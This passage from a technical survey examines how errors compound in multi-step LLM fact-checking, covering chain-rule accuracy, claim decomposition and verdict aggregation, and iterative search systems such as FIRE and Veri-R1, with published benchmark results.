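The Acme claim takes about five steps: read the claim, identify the founder, find the founder's birthplace, find the country it is in, and compare that country with the claim. By the definition of conditional probability, the chance that the first two steps are both right is

P(step 1 right) × P(step 2 right, given that step 1 was right)

Each further step adds another factor. For K steps,

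P(all K steps right) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_K

where p_k is the probability that step k is right, given that all the earlier steps were right. This is the chain rule, and it holds however the steps depend on one another. If every factor has the same value p, the product is p^K:

| Accuracy per step | All five steps right | All ten steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |

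In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to show that a chain's chance of having no errors falls to s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is the accuracy per step. For s = 50%, that is about seven steps at 90% accuracy, 14 at 95% and 69 at 99%, so a small improvement per step can make much longer chains possible. They present this as a simplified calculation, and their experiments show that accuracy per step does not stay constant.

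### Correlated errors, corrections and luck

Researchers usually know each step's average accuracy, not p_k. Suppose each of five steps is right for 95% of claims. If all the errors fall on the same claims, 95% of the chains have no errors. If each step fails on a different 5% of claims, only 75% do. Independent errors give 77%, close to the worst case, so errors that cluster on difficult claims spoil fewer chains than multiplying the five averages would suggest.

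However, clustering makes agreement between models less reassuring. Eldifrawi and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-OSS-120B an AVeriTeC claim that the US Surgeon General "previously said" masks were not effective in protecting the public from coronavirus. The retrieved evidence described early advice against buying and wearing masks, which officials later reversed. All three models judged the claim false, and Eldifrawi and colleagues concluded that the dataset's label of "true" was out of date. But the claim was about what the Surgeon General had said earlier, and a later reversal doesn't change that. The three models had read the same passage, and they seem to have misread the claim in the same way.

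One error can also make another more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each. On every turn, the model received a word and added its number to a running total. The team replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones and tested its accuracy on turn 100. They scored only the addition on that turn, so an earlier wrong total didn't count against the model. Accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, even for very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2.

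Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show this effect, even when all their earlier answers were wrong. But avoiding new errors doesn't correct an old one. If a model adds correctly to a wrong total, the result is still wrong, and careful reasoning about Peter Jackson's education gives no information about Tolkien's.

Sometimes a later step does correct an earlier one. Let x be the probability that the system is on the right track, p the probability that it stays there at the next step, and c the probability that it returns after going wrong. After one more step,

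new x = p × x + c × (1 − x)

Suppose each step has a probability p of keeping a correct system on track and a probability c of correcting an earlier mistake. With p = 0.95 and c = 0.2, a system that starts on track has an 85% chance of being on track after five steps, compared with 77% when c = 0. Over a very long chain, that chance settles at 80% when c = 0.2, but falls towards zero when c = 0. Systems that check each step are designed to raise c. In a single pass, c is probably low for retrieval errors, because the judge may detect that a passage is about the wrong person but can't search again.

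Errors can also disappear by accident. When Singh and Pawar ran their pipeline on Gemini 2.5 Flash with no checks, 39% of the false figures did not appear in the final reports. Some of these may have been left out rather than corrected, so 39% is not a correction rate.

Finally, a broken chain can end at the right verdict. If this happens with probability g, then

P(right verdict) = P(flawless chain) + P(broken chain) × g

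If a chain is flawless 77% of the time and a broken chain amounts to a random guess among three verdicts (g = 1/3), accuracy is 85%. If most claims are false and broken chains usually end in "refuted", g could be 0.7, and accuracy would be 93%.

The misread claim about Earth would also get the right verdict by luck, because the system returns "false" if any part of a claim is false, and "Earth is a star" is false. Without the word "star", the same misreading would make the system accept that Earth is flat. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) notes more generally that mistakes in splitting a claim or labelling its parts can lead to a wrong final verdict.

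The full-store experiment by Pavlíček and colleagues gives a rough idea of how large this effect is in fact-checking. On claims with gold evidence, the single-pass system got about 60% of verdicts right, but it had both a complete packet and the right verdict on only about 42% of these claims. Luck may explain only part of the difference.

### Inherited errors in Omanic

To measure how much damage earlier errors do, researchers need to know whether a later step would have failed anyway. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, March 2026) provides a test that separates these failures from those caused by earlier errors. It has 967 four-step questions, and human reviewers checked the answer to every step. The models answer from memory, without retrieved passages.

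One question requires four facts:

1. The author of the play *Candida* is Bernard Shaw.
2. Shaw was a citizen of Ireland.
3. Seven candidates can form 35 different committees of three.
4. The Irish party founded 35 years before 1968 is Fine Gael.

In independent evaluation, the model gets the correct answers to the earlier steps, while in chain evaluation it uses its own. Among models that answered without writing out their reasoning, the average error rate on step 4 was 33.0% in chain evaluation and 28.3% in independent evaluation. Most failures on step 4 would therefore have happened even with correct inputs. Reasoning step by step lowered the error rates, but errors still accumulated along the chain.

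The table compares accuracy on the separate steps with accuracy on the full four-option question. The "multiplied" column is the product of the four step accuracies, which is the accuracy we would expect on the full question if errors were independent and a wrong step never led to the right answer by luck.

| Model | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Multiplied | Full question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
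| GPT-5.4, direct | 86% | 87% | 85% | 66% | 42% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct | 91% | 88% | 87% | 68% | 48% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, direct | 89% | 87% | 86% | 66% | 44% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4, step by step | 94% | 96% | 93% | 80% | 66% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, step by step | 94% | 96% | 93% | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, step by step | 94% | 96% | 92% | 78% | 65% | 73% |

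Step 4 was the hardest for all 15 models with published step results. The models scored one to eight points higher on the full questions than multiplying their step accuracies predicts. Luck could explain this, since a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. A model that counted 34 committees instead of 35 would look for a party founded in 1934 and would probably still choose Fine Gael, which dates from 1933. Errors that cluster on the same questions would also raise scores above the prediction.

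The format may therefore hide some of the damage from earlier errors, and a short list of verdicts could do the same in fact-checking. Even when models got all four steps right separately, they answered only about 60% of the full questions correctly without step-by-step reasoning. Gu and colleagues found that such reasoning added 21.9 points in this group, but almost nothing when the model had got three of the four steps wrong.

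### A theoretical limit on a single response

*A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, September 2025) proposes a mathematical limit on how accurately a model can answer multi-step questions in a single pass. A single pass here means one response from the model, including any reasoning it writes out, rather than one round of search.

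The bound uses two quantities, measured in bits. The demand, β, is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the question and the passages are known. For example, 1,024 equally likely answers correspond to 10 bits. The capacity, C, is the entropy of the model's output, which limits how much information the output can carry. The model must use only the supplied text, and its final answer must come from that one output.

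An output can't remove more uncertainty than its own entropy, so at least β − C bits must remain. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how accurate an answer can be when that much uncertainty is left. Combining the two gives

h(Acc) + (1 − Acc) × log₂(N − 1) ≥ β − C

where Acc is the accuracy and N is the number of possible answers. The term h(Acc) is the uncertainty about whether the answer is right, which is never more than one bit. The other term allows for the uncertainty about which answer is right when the model's answer is wrong. If all the answers are about equally likely, the bound simplifies to

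Acc ≤ (C + 1)/β

with a maximum of 100%. A demand of 10 bits and a capacity of 4 would limit accuracy to 50%.

Wan and colleagues call the predicted drop an "accuracy cliff", but the formula describes a slope. When demand is 10% above C + 1, the limit is still 91%. The steep drop comes from a further assumption about how demand grows:

β = β₀ + α × L × γ^(h − 1)

Here L is the length of the text, h is the number of steps, and the other values are constants. If γ = 2, each extra step doubles the part of the demand that depends on length.

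They tested the prediction on 7,200 artificial questions with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The texts contained many statements similar to the ones the model needed. These are some of the results for the 14B model, scored by how closely the words of its answer matched the correct answer, with 1 as a perfect score:

| Method and length of text | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
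| Direct answer, 500 tokens | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Step by step, 500 tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Step by step, 10,000 tokens | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Separate call for each step, 10,000 tokens | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

The score drops much more than multiplying the per-step scores would predict. A score of 0.96 per step would give about 0.85 over four steps, but the model scored 0.09 when it reasoned step by step through the long text. Part of the difference comes from the test, because the recipe for four-step questions called for 2.8 times as many similar statements as the recipe for one-step questions.

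The predicted curve fits the step-by-step scores closely, with an average error of 0.03, but this is weak support for the theory. Wan and colleagues chose four constants to fit 24 average scores for each method, rather than measuring demand or capacity. Multiplying C + 1, β₀ and α by the same number leaves the curve unchanged, so the scores can't determine the model's capacity.

Applying the theorem to this test is also a problem because the passages determine every answer, so a perfect reader would have no uncertainty left. β is then zero by the paper's definition, and the theorem allows perfect accuracy. The fitted β seems to measure how hard the answer is to work out instead.

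The bound doesn't prove that models that reason at length must fail on long chains, because a longer response can carry more information and the experiments allowed at most 4,096 tokens. In the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers in one response without writing out its reasoning, while GPT-5 with reasoning could add more than 2,000.

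The bound also doesn't cover systems that make several calls or use tools, since a search can bring in new information between responses. Wan and colleagues leave that analysis to future work. Their system, which makes a separate call for each step, averaged 0.86 on questions with two to four steps, compared with 0.73 for step-by-step reasoning in one response.

The bound barely constrains fact-checking, even within a single response, because choosing among four verdicts takes at most two bits, which one word can carry.

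## Does splitting a claim into parts contain errors or multiply them?

Many fact-checkers split a claim into sub-claims and check each one separately. This can keep a mistake about one part from affecting the others, and it lets a reader see which part failed. But splitting also means the system can make mistakes when it writes the sub-claims and when it combines their verdicts.

The usual procedure has four steps:

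1. A language model rewrites the claim as a list of sub-claims, each stating one fact.
2. The system searches for evidence on each sub-claim.
3. The judge gives a verdict on each sub-claim.
4. A fixed rule, or another call to a model, combines those verdicts into one.

Suppose a system accepts a claim only if the evidence supports every part, and the claim is "Mira founded Acme, and it has made a profit in every year except 2020". Both halves are true. The first sub-claim, that Mira founded Acme, is easy to write. The table shows three ways to write the second.

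| Fault | Second sub-claim | What the search finds | Verdict on this part | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Acme has made a profit in every year except 2020. | Acme's accounts | Supported | Supported |
| Lost qualifier | Acme has made a profit in every year. | Acme's accounts, with a loss in 2020 | Refuted | Refuted |
| Unresolved pronoun | It has made a profit in every year except 2020. | Other companies' accounts | NEI | NEI |

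The judge reads its evidence correctly in all three cases, but the claim gets three different verdicts.

Such faults are not rare. *VetScore* (2026), which presents a method for scoring long answers to veterinary questions, examined 120 randomly chosen segments of text and the sub-claims made from them. It found faults in 11, including five where the meaning had shifted slightly and two with an unresolved reference. Correcting them changed the scores of the affected segments by only 0.07 on average. A bad sub-claim can do more harm in a system that gives a single verdict, because it can reverse the verdict instead of shifting a score slightly.

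Some claims are also no easier to check after splitting. "The founder of Acme was born in France" splits into "Acme has a founder", which is trivial, and "Acme's founder was born in France", which is as hard to check as the original. And as the Lyon shop example showed, evidence can support every part of a claim without supporting the claim as a whole.

### Combining the verdicts

Most systems accept a claim only if they accept all its parts. Zheng and Lee (2025), in *Reasoning-CV*, write this rule as

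V = v₁ ∧ v₂ ∧ … ∧ vₚ

where V is the verdict on the claim, v₁ to vₚ are the verdicts on its p parts, and ∧ means "and". One false refutation is enough to reject a true claim, however many other parts the judge got right.

The chain rule applies here too, with parts in place of steps. If the judge wrongly rejects each true part 5% of the time, independently of the others, the system accepts 90% of true claims with two parts, 66% of those with eight and 31% of those with 23.

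Wrongly rejecting a true part helps when the whole claim is false. Suppose one of eight parts is false and the judge misses it 20% of the time. The system rejects the claim 86% of the time, rather than 80%, because it sometimes wrongly rejects at least one of the seven true parts. Finer splitting therefore tends to lower accuracy on true claims and raise it on false ones, so its measured effect depends partly on the share of claims in the dataset that are true.

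*CREDENCE* (2026) describes a rule under which a claim is refuted if any part is refuted, NEI if no part is refuted but at least one is NEI, and supported if every part is supported. The paper argues for splitting because, when the judge reads a claim as a whole, strong support for two parts can hide a contradiction of the third. Elsewhere, though, it describes a majority vote, which would bring that error back because two supported parts would outvote the refuted one.

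In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) take the harmonic mean of the judge's scores for the parts of a long text and accept the text if the mean exceeds 0.5. With scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the mean is 0.42 and the system rejects the text. With nine scores of 0.9 and one of 0.2, the mean is 0.67 and the system accepts it. Under this rule, a single false refutation is less likely to get a long text rejected, but the system is also more likely to accept one that contains a single falsehood.

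### Gains in some studies, losses in others

Early results did not settle whether splitting helps. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) split claims into individual facts, typically two to four per claim, and accepted a claim if the document supported all of them. Splitting hardly changed GPT-4's performance and had mixed results for smaller specialised checkers. Because it multiplied time and cost by two to four, they advised against splitting until it clearly improved accuracy.

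*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) tries to explain why some studies found that splitting claims improved fact-checking and others found that it made it worse. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) reports that the earlier paper found a larger benefit for weaker judges, which gain more from having simpler statements to check. Splitting can also add noise by fragmenting a claim too far or dropping its context.

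Magomere and colleagues reprint some of that study's results on long answers from Microsoft's Copilot. With FActScore, a widely used splitting prompt, the answers were split into an average of 73 sub-claims each, and the system's balanced accuracy was 50.2%, when guessing would give 50%. With VeriScore, a more selective prompt, the average was 28 sub-claims and balanced accuracy was 52.2%. These results include no test on unsplit answers, so they don't show how much of the low accuracy came from splitting.

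Zheng and Lee ran the direct comparison in May 2025 with MiniCheck-7B, a model trained to check claims against documents. They supplied the gold evidence, so retrieval could not cause the difference. The scores are macro-F1:

| Claims | Whole claim | Split with the FActScore prompt |
|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | 89.5 | 85.7 |
| HoVer, two linked facts | 82.6 | 78.4 |
| HoVer, three linked facts | 71.7 | 61.7 |
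| HoVer, four linked facts | 67.0 | 53.1 |

The loss grew with the number of linked facts in a claim, likely because such claims identify people and things indirectly (e.g. "the founder of Acme"). When a sub-claim loses the link, it is no longer clear who or what it is about.

The splitting method matters too. PACAR, another system that splits claims, had a previously reported score of 94.4 on FEVEROUS, while GPT-4o scored 91.6 on whole claims. On the HoVer claims with four linked facts, PACAR's previously reported score was 70.0, while GPT-4o scored 73.5.

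Zheng and Lee noticed that GPT-4o, when it reasons step by step, already checks each key fact in a claim without separate calls. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to do the same. Training raised its average score from 70.9 to 82.1 on the datasets that supplied its training claims, and from 71.3 to 79.7 on other datasets, where GPT-4o scored 78.2. Checking facts while reasoning may also explain why strong judges gain little from splitting claims.

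### Matching the evidence to each part

*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, which Mahmud Elahi Akhter and colleagues published in February 2026, attributes the conflicting results to which evidence accompanies each sub-claim and how reliable the sub-claim verdicts are. It also cites a 2024 study by Miriam Wanner and colleagues, who found that the effect of splitting depends on the method used.

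Akhter and colleagues took 399 complex claims from Twitter posts about five breaking news events. GPT-3.5 split them into 1,169 sub-claims, which the team checked by hand. They used news articles published within two days of each event as evidence. Annotators labelled every sub-claim true, false or unverified and highlighted the sentences that justified the label.

Qwen3-14B then judged the claims under several conditions. In the "repeated" condition, the prompt gave all the claim's evidence after every sub-claim. In the "matched" condition, each sub-claim came only with its own highlighted sentences. The team also varied whether the prompt included verdicts on the sub-claims, and whether these came from the annotators, from Qwen3-14B itself or from a graph neural network, a smaller model that represents posts and articles as a network. The scores are macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 1:

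| What the judge read | No sub-claim verdicts | Annotators' verdicts | Qwen's verdicts | Graph network's verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole claim | 0.564 | – | – | – |
| Sub-claims, repeated evidence | 0.581 | 0.587 | 0.434 | 0.442 |
| Sub-claims, matched evidence | 0.549 | 0.627 | 0.596 | 0.584 |

Matched evidence with the annotators' verdicts gave the best score, 0.627, a statistically significant improvement over the whole claim. A working system would have neither aid, so this score is closer to an upper limit than to an expected result. Without the verdicts, matched evidence brought no clear gain over the whole claim, scoring slightly lower on macro-F1 and slightly higher on balanced accuracy (62% against 61%).

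Performance fell most when the judge received predicted verdicts with repeated evidence. Both rows use the same predictions, so the difference comes from the evidence the judge read with them. With matched evidence, the judge could compare each verdict with the few sentences behind it, and it was prompted not to trust the verdicts blindly. It had to search a longer prompt when the evidence was repeated, up to 40,960 tokens compared with 16,384 for matched evidence. The extra length may have lowered accuracy, as it did in the padding experiments of Bernardelle and colleagues.

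The columns with predicted verdicts also seem to come from a much smaller sample. The team left out unverified claims at this stage, and the published percentages imply about 55 true or false claims in the test set, compared with 274 in the full data. Differences between those columns and the others are therefore less certain than they look when reported to three decimal places.

Two other datasets had no human-matched evidence, so the team could test only repeated evidence without verdicts. On 163 claims from COVID-Fact, splitting changed macro-F1 from 0.737 to 0.725, a difference that could be due to chance. On 1,181 claims from MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects, splitting lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688.

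The judge was far from perfect even when given a correct verdict on every part, and one of the team's examples suggests why. A post reported that a Germanwings plane carrying 148 people had crashed in southern France on its way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. There were 150 people on board, so the annotators marked the sub-claim about the number false. The dataset labels the whole post true because it was an early report and right about everything else, but a rule requiring every part to be true would label it false.

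### Abstaining on a part

Suppose a claim has three true parts and the judge gets two right. If it abstains on the third, the three-outcome rule returns NEI, and the system can search again or ask a person. If it wrongly refutes the third, the rule returns "refuted", and nothing prompts the system to look further. If a model combines the verdicts instead of the rule, it can rely on the other parts when one is unverified, but a false refutation pushes it towards the wrong answer.

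This advantage depends on the rule for combining the verdicts on the parts. If the only outcomes are "supported" and "not supported", abstaining on one part rejects the whole claim, just as refuting that part would.

Akhter and colleagues support the argument by comparing their two sources of predicted verdicts, Qwen3-14B and a graph network. Qwen was better at judging sub-claims, with a macro-F1 of 56.9 against the network's 45.8. The network abstained on 35.0% of sub-claims, compared with 15.8% for Qwen. The published rates imply that Qwen called 58 of 240 sub-claims false, 16 of them correctly, while the network called 13 false, two of them correctly. Yet with matched evidence, the two sets of verdicts led to nearly the same score on whole claims.

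The team attributes this result to the network's caution. That is plausible, but the two models differ in many other ways, and the network's score on whole claims varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 0.12). The network also missed nearly every false sub-claim. It is unclear how many of these there were, because the published error rates imply 51 in the test set, while the description of the dataset implies about 21. A cleaner test would change some of one model's false refutations to abstentions and leave everything else the same.

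### Questions that make the judge too strict

A system could also split only the claims that need it. Chungkham (2025), in *Improving reasoning of Large Language Models for fact checking real-world complex claims*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested this on 2,495 numerical claims from QuanTemp, whose labels are true, false and conflicting. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote yes-or-no sub-questions, and the judge read them together with the claim and the evidence in a single prompt. These are the F1 scores for Llama 3.1 8B:

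| Method | True | False | Conflicting | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never split | 41.2 | 66.7 | 30.6 | 46.2 |
| Always split | 31.7 | 64.8 | 38.8 | 45.1 |
| Adaptive splitting | 35.9 | 67.8 | 39.4 | 47.7 |

Splitting helped when one detail of a claim lacked support. One claim was that Donald Trump had let federal contractors "double offshoring jobs" in his first 18 months in office. Without sub-questions, the model found evidence of a lot of offshoring and returned "true". With a sub-question about the doubling, it found that the evidence did not establish this and correctly returned "conflicting".

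On true claims, the sub-questions often made the judge too strict. One claim was that Senator Rand Paul's 2011 budget "included a big cut in the CDC", the US public health agency. The evidence showed a proposed cut of 20%, which was enough to support the claim. One sub-question was whether the proposed budget significantly reduced the agency's funding. But the model also considered whether the cut had ever taken effect, found no answer and returned "conflicting".

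Chungkham examined 40 errors the judge made on true claims that had been split, and attributed 24 to this kind of overthinking and 12 to noisy evidence. The judge read ten passages whether or not the claim was split, so passages found for the sub-questions replaced some of those found for the claim itself.

To decide when to split, Chungkham first recorded how many sub-questions a model needed to reach the right verdict on each of 1,500 training claims. A program then chose the number of sub-questions for each new claim by comparing the model's internal representation of it with those of the training claims. This gained only 1.5 points over never splitting. Splitting just the claims labelled conflicting would have raised macro-F1 to 52.9, but a system would need to know the labels in advance to do that.

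The results differed for other models. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest when it always used sub-questions (46.4, against 39.1 without them), mainly because it almost never recognised conflicting claims without them. DeepSeek-R1 7B gained one point. A fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B rose from 51.3 to 52.3 with constant splitting and to 53.7 with adaptive splitting.

Sampling several answers helped Llama 3.1 8B more than splitting claims into sub-questions did. In *Think Right, Not More*, Chungkham, V and colleagues (2025) had the model reason about each claim ten times and trained a second model to pick the best attempt. This method scored 53.2 without sub-questions and 51.8 with them. They think that ten attempts already cover the different aspects of a claim, and that questions about side issues distract the model.

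### Choosing how finely to split

Lu and colleagues let a program learn how far to break a claim down. They measure the size of a statement by its atomicity:

atomicity = log₂(number of facts)

A statement with one fact has an atomicity of 0, one with two facts has 1, and one with four has 2. The models used as judges differed in how many facts per statement they handled best. With retrieved evidence, Llama 3 8B was most confident about statements with one fact, while a version of T5-3B trained for fact-checking was most confident about statements with four.

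Their program decides whether to split each statement in two or leave it alone. It is trained by reinforcement learning, and the reward is the change in the judge's confidence. Confidence here is the gap between the probabilities the judge assigns to "true" and "false". Measuring it doesn't require correct labels for the new sub-claims, and in their tests it correlated strongly with accuracy (0.88).

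The paper reports an average accuracy gain of 12 points, but this holds only for claims taken from answers by the search engine Perplexity. The table compares the learned program with the best of four fixed splitting methods, using Llama 3 8B as the judge and retrieved evidence:

| Claims | Best fixed method | Learned splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, two facts | 68.0% | 75.3% |
| Perplexity, four facts | 60.1% | 66.4% |
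| ChatGPT, two facts | 81.5% | 75.8% |
| ChatGPT, four facts | 88.7% | 65.2% |

Averaged over all the ways Lu and colleagues prompted the judge, learned splitting was about 11 points less accurate on ChatGPT's claims than the fixed methods, even though the judge's confidence rose. They nevertheless call the change in accuracy on these claims negligible.

The all-parts-true rule may explain both results. On ChatGPT's four-fact claims, several fixed methods scored exactly 83.5%, probably because they rejected every claim and 83.5% of the claims contained an error. The corresponding figure for Perplexity's four-fact claims is 39.2%. Learned splitting did better on Perplexity's claims, most of which were true, and worse on ChatGPT's, most of which were false. This would be expected if learned splitting simply made the system reject fewer claims.

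A later test fits this explanation. When Magomere and colleagues ran the learned program on the long Copilot answers, it produced fewer than two sub-claims per answer on average. The system correctly identified 94% of the supported answers but only 8% of the unsupported ones.

### Training the splitter

Magomere and colleagues trained the model that writes the sub-claims. They prompt it to find the checkable part of a sentence, replace pronouns and other unclear references, and note relationships such as cause or time before writing the sub-claims. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate about 13,700 examples from the 405-billion-parameter Llama. They then used reinforcement learning with three rewards, for correct formatting, for sub-claims that led the judge to the right verdict, and for passing a quality checklist. The checklist covers the faults in the Acme example because it requires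 each sub-claim to keep the necessary qualifiers and name what it refers to.

These are averages over six test settings:

| Splitter | Sub-claims per text | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, FActScore prompt | 22.9 | 65.5 |
| Learned splitting of Lu and colleagues | 1.7 | 65.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, new prompt, untrained | 7.8 | 69.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, VeriScore prompt | 8.3 | 69.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, new prompt | 8.7 | 71.1 |
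| Llama 3.3 70B, new prompt | 8.2 | 71.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, new prompt, trained | 8.1 | 71.8 |

Training added 2.6 points and made the small model perform as well as much larger ones. The comparison with Lu and colleagues' program is less informative, because that program used its original judge while the others used a specialised version of MiniCheck.

When the splitter was rewarded only for format and the judge's success, it learned to split less, averaging 1.5 sub-claims on the two-fact Perplexity claims. Its score on those claims rose from 67.5 to 72.7, but its score on FELM, a set of ChatGPT answers to general-knowledge questions, fell from 68.6 to 64.9. Adding the imitation stage and the checklist raised the FELM score to 67.2, still slightly below the untrained model's score.

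The trained splitter also beat the untrained version on macro-F1 in five of the six settings when paired with ClearCheck-8B, a judge it had not trained with. The exception was the Copilot answers, where the trained version scored 18.7 and the untrained one 24.9. Those answers produced more than 30 sub-claims each, and ClearCheck rejected too many of them.

Magomere and colleagues did not test the judge on unsplit texts, so their results show which splitter is best but not whether splitting is worthwhile. They also left out claims that link several facts, where Zheng and Lee found the largest losses.

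## Does searching again repair the verdict?

Splitting a claim can't supply a fact that no search has found. If the packet for the Acme claim lacks the sentence about Alder, the system needs another search, which the model can trigger in iterative search. Whether the new search improves the verdict depends on several decisions, any of which the model can get wrong.

### How the loop can fail

In each round, the system decides whether the packet settles the claim, which fact is missing, how to search for it and which passages to keep. These are the typical mistakes:

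| Decision | Possible mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is the packet sufficient? | Stopping too early | The model reads that Mira was born in Alder, assumes Alder is in France and stops. |
| Is the packet sufficient? | Searching for too long | The packet already has all three passages, but the model searches again. |
| What is missing? | Asking for the wrong fact | The model asks where Acme has its offices. |
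| What should the query be? | Repeating an old query | The model searches for the founder's birthplace again and gets the same results. |
| What should the query be? | Seeking only confirmation | The model searches for "Alder, France" and never learns of the Belgian Alder where Mira was born. |
| Which passages should stay? | Dropping a needed one | A new page about Alder replaces the sentence that names the founder. |

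Models often repeat themselves when they search again. When Pavlíček and colleagues ran their tool agent on the small Wikipedia stores, 99 of its 193 investigations ended because it repeated an action. On AVeriTeC, the agent ended all 100 investigations itself, but 31 of them still listed an open question. Xie and colleagues, who developed FIRE, also found that models repeated queries after being told to look for new information. A program that stopped the loop when two consecutive queries or results were nearly identical cut the search cost for 631 claims from $0.44 to $0.29, with no loss of accuracy. A prompt asking for more varied queries did not help.

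A model can also stop searching early because it has found a plausible answer, as the agents in *DRNOISE* did after reading a false summary. One way to look for opposing evidence is to search for a negated version of the claim, as Biswas and Uzuner do. The checker in *DeepFact* (2026) plans broad queries to find relevant documents and narrow questions to extract details from them.

*EMULATE* (Hong, Luo and Wan, 2025) divides the decisions among separate model calls. One ranks the search results by relevance and credibility, another checks whether a page adds anything useful, and a third decides whether the evidence is sufficient. Removing the ranking call lowered F1 on the false claims of one dataset from 0.68 to 0.57. The order in which a system reads its search results, like the query, can therefore affect its verdicts.

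### FIRE searches only when it is unsure

FIRE, a method from 2024, uses a single prompt to decide whether to stop searching and to write the next query. The prompt gives the model the claim and any evidence found so far. The model returns true or false if it is confident, and otherwise writes a query. The program adds Google's result snippets to the evidence and repeats the prompt until the model answers or reaches the limit. At the limit, the model must answer true or false, with no NEI option. The first prompt contains no evidence, so the model can answer from memory without searching.

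Xie and colleagues chose FIRE's settings on Factcheck-Bench and tested it on 559 claims from three other datasets. They compared it with FacTool and FactCheck-GPT, which write all their queries in advance, and with SAFE, which writes them one at a time but runs a fixed number of searches. The table shows F1 on true claims, F1 on false claims, and the total cost for all 559 claims, with GPT-4o as the model.

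| System | FacTool-QA | FELM-WK | BingCheck | Model cost | Search cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool | 0.84 / 0.58 | 0.60 / 0.64 | 0.68 / 0.56 | $24.76 | $3.67 |
| FactCheck-GPT | 0.84 / 0.60 | 0.67 / 0.61 | 0.77 / 0.59 | $21.41 | – |
| SAFE | 0.90 / 0.71 | 0.75 / 0.65 | 0.87 / 0.65 | $6.34 | $2.93 |
| FIRE | 0.90 / 0.68 | 0.77 / 0.63 | 0.87 / 0.68 | $3.35 | $0.60 |
| FIRE without search | 0.88 / 0.57 | 0.77 / 0.65 | 0.88 / 0.71 | $1.70 | none |

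FIRE was about as accurate as SAFE at roughly half the model cost and a fifth of the search cost. The paper's headline savings are larger, with model costs 7.6 times lower and search costs 16.5 times lower, but these figures are for GPT-4o-mini and are averaged over the competing systems. Compared with SAFE alone, FIRE with GPT-4o-mini cut model costs by a factor of about 3 and search costs by a factor of about 15.

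Much of FIRE's saving came from searching less. Judging by the reported price of about $0.00105 per search, SAFE ran five searches per claim, while FIRE with GPT-4o-mini ran about one for every three claims. With GPT-4o, removing search hurt FIRE on FacTool-QA but slightly improved its results on the other two datasets. Most of these claims are therefore a poor test of whether another search can repair a verdict, because the model already knew or could guess the answer.

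Xie and colleagues also tried to curb overconfidence by forcing GPT-4o-mini to search. On Factcheck-Bench, F1 on true claims was 0.87 with the default rule, 0.86 with at least one search, and 0.84 with at least two. F1 on false claims was 0.67, 0.67, and 0.64, respectively. The cost of searching nearly doubled. Xie and colleagues suggest that the extra results added noise.

This result is limited because the claims were mostly easy and the program does not seem to have forced two searches every time. The "at least two" setting cost only enough for about 1.3 searches per claim. The team examined 135 of FIRE's errors and attributed 30 to insufficient or inaccurate retrieved evidence and 16 to the model's faulty memory. Better searching might have prevented these 46 errors, about a third of those examined. Most of the others came from bad labels, unclear claims, faulty reasoning or disputed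 questions.

FIRE has since performed well on claims like these. When Hong and colleagues ran it with GPT-4.1 in 2025, it had the second-best macro-F1 on all three of their datasets (0.76 to 0.78), behind their own system (0.80 to 0.81). Results are weaker where evidence is hard to find. Usmanova and colleagues tested a FIRE-style agent with Claude Opus 4.8, and it improved on a single search for AVeriTeC but not for ClimateCheck. On both datasets, it scored well below the results with gold evidence.

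### Training a small model to search

FIRE relies on a prompt, whereas *Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trains 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 to run the loop. During training, the model attempts each claim several times. In each attempt, it writes a plan, searches a fixed collection up to three times, reasons about the results, and returns a verdict with the passages that justify it. A program scores the attempts, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to repeat those that score above the average for that claim.

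The score is

reward = 2 × L × w + E + F

L is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. E is the number of gold passages the model cited, divided by the number of passages that are either gold or cited. F is 1 if the model followed the required format. The validity weight, w, is 1 if the model cited all the gold passages, 0.5 if it cited more than half, and 0 otherwise. For claims labelled NEI, w is always 1.

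If the model correctly returns "supported" for the Acme claim in the right format, its reward depends on the passages it cites:

| Passages cited | Verdict part (2 × L × w) | E | F | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three gold passages | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| All three, plus three irrelevant ones | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Two of the three | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 2.67 |
| One of the three | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

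A lucky verdict with little evidence therefore earns no credit for being right.

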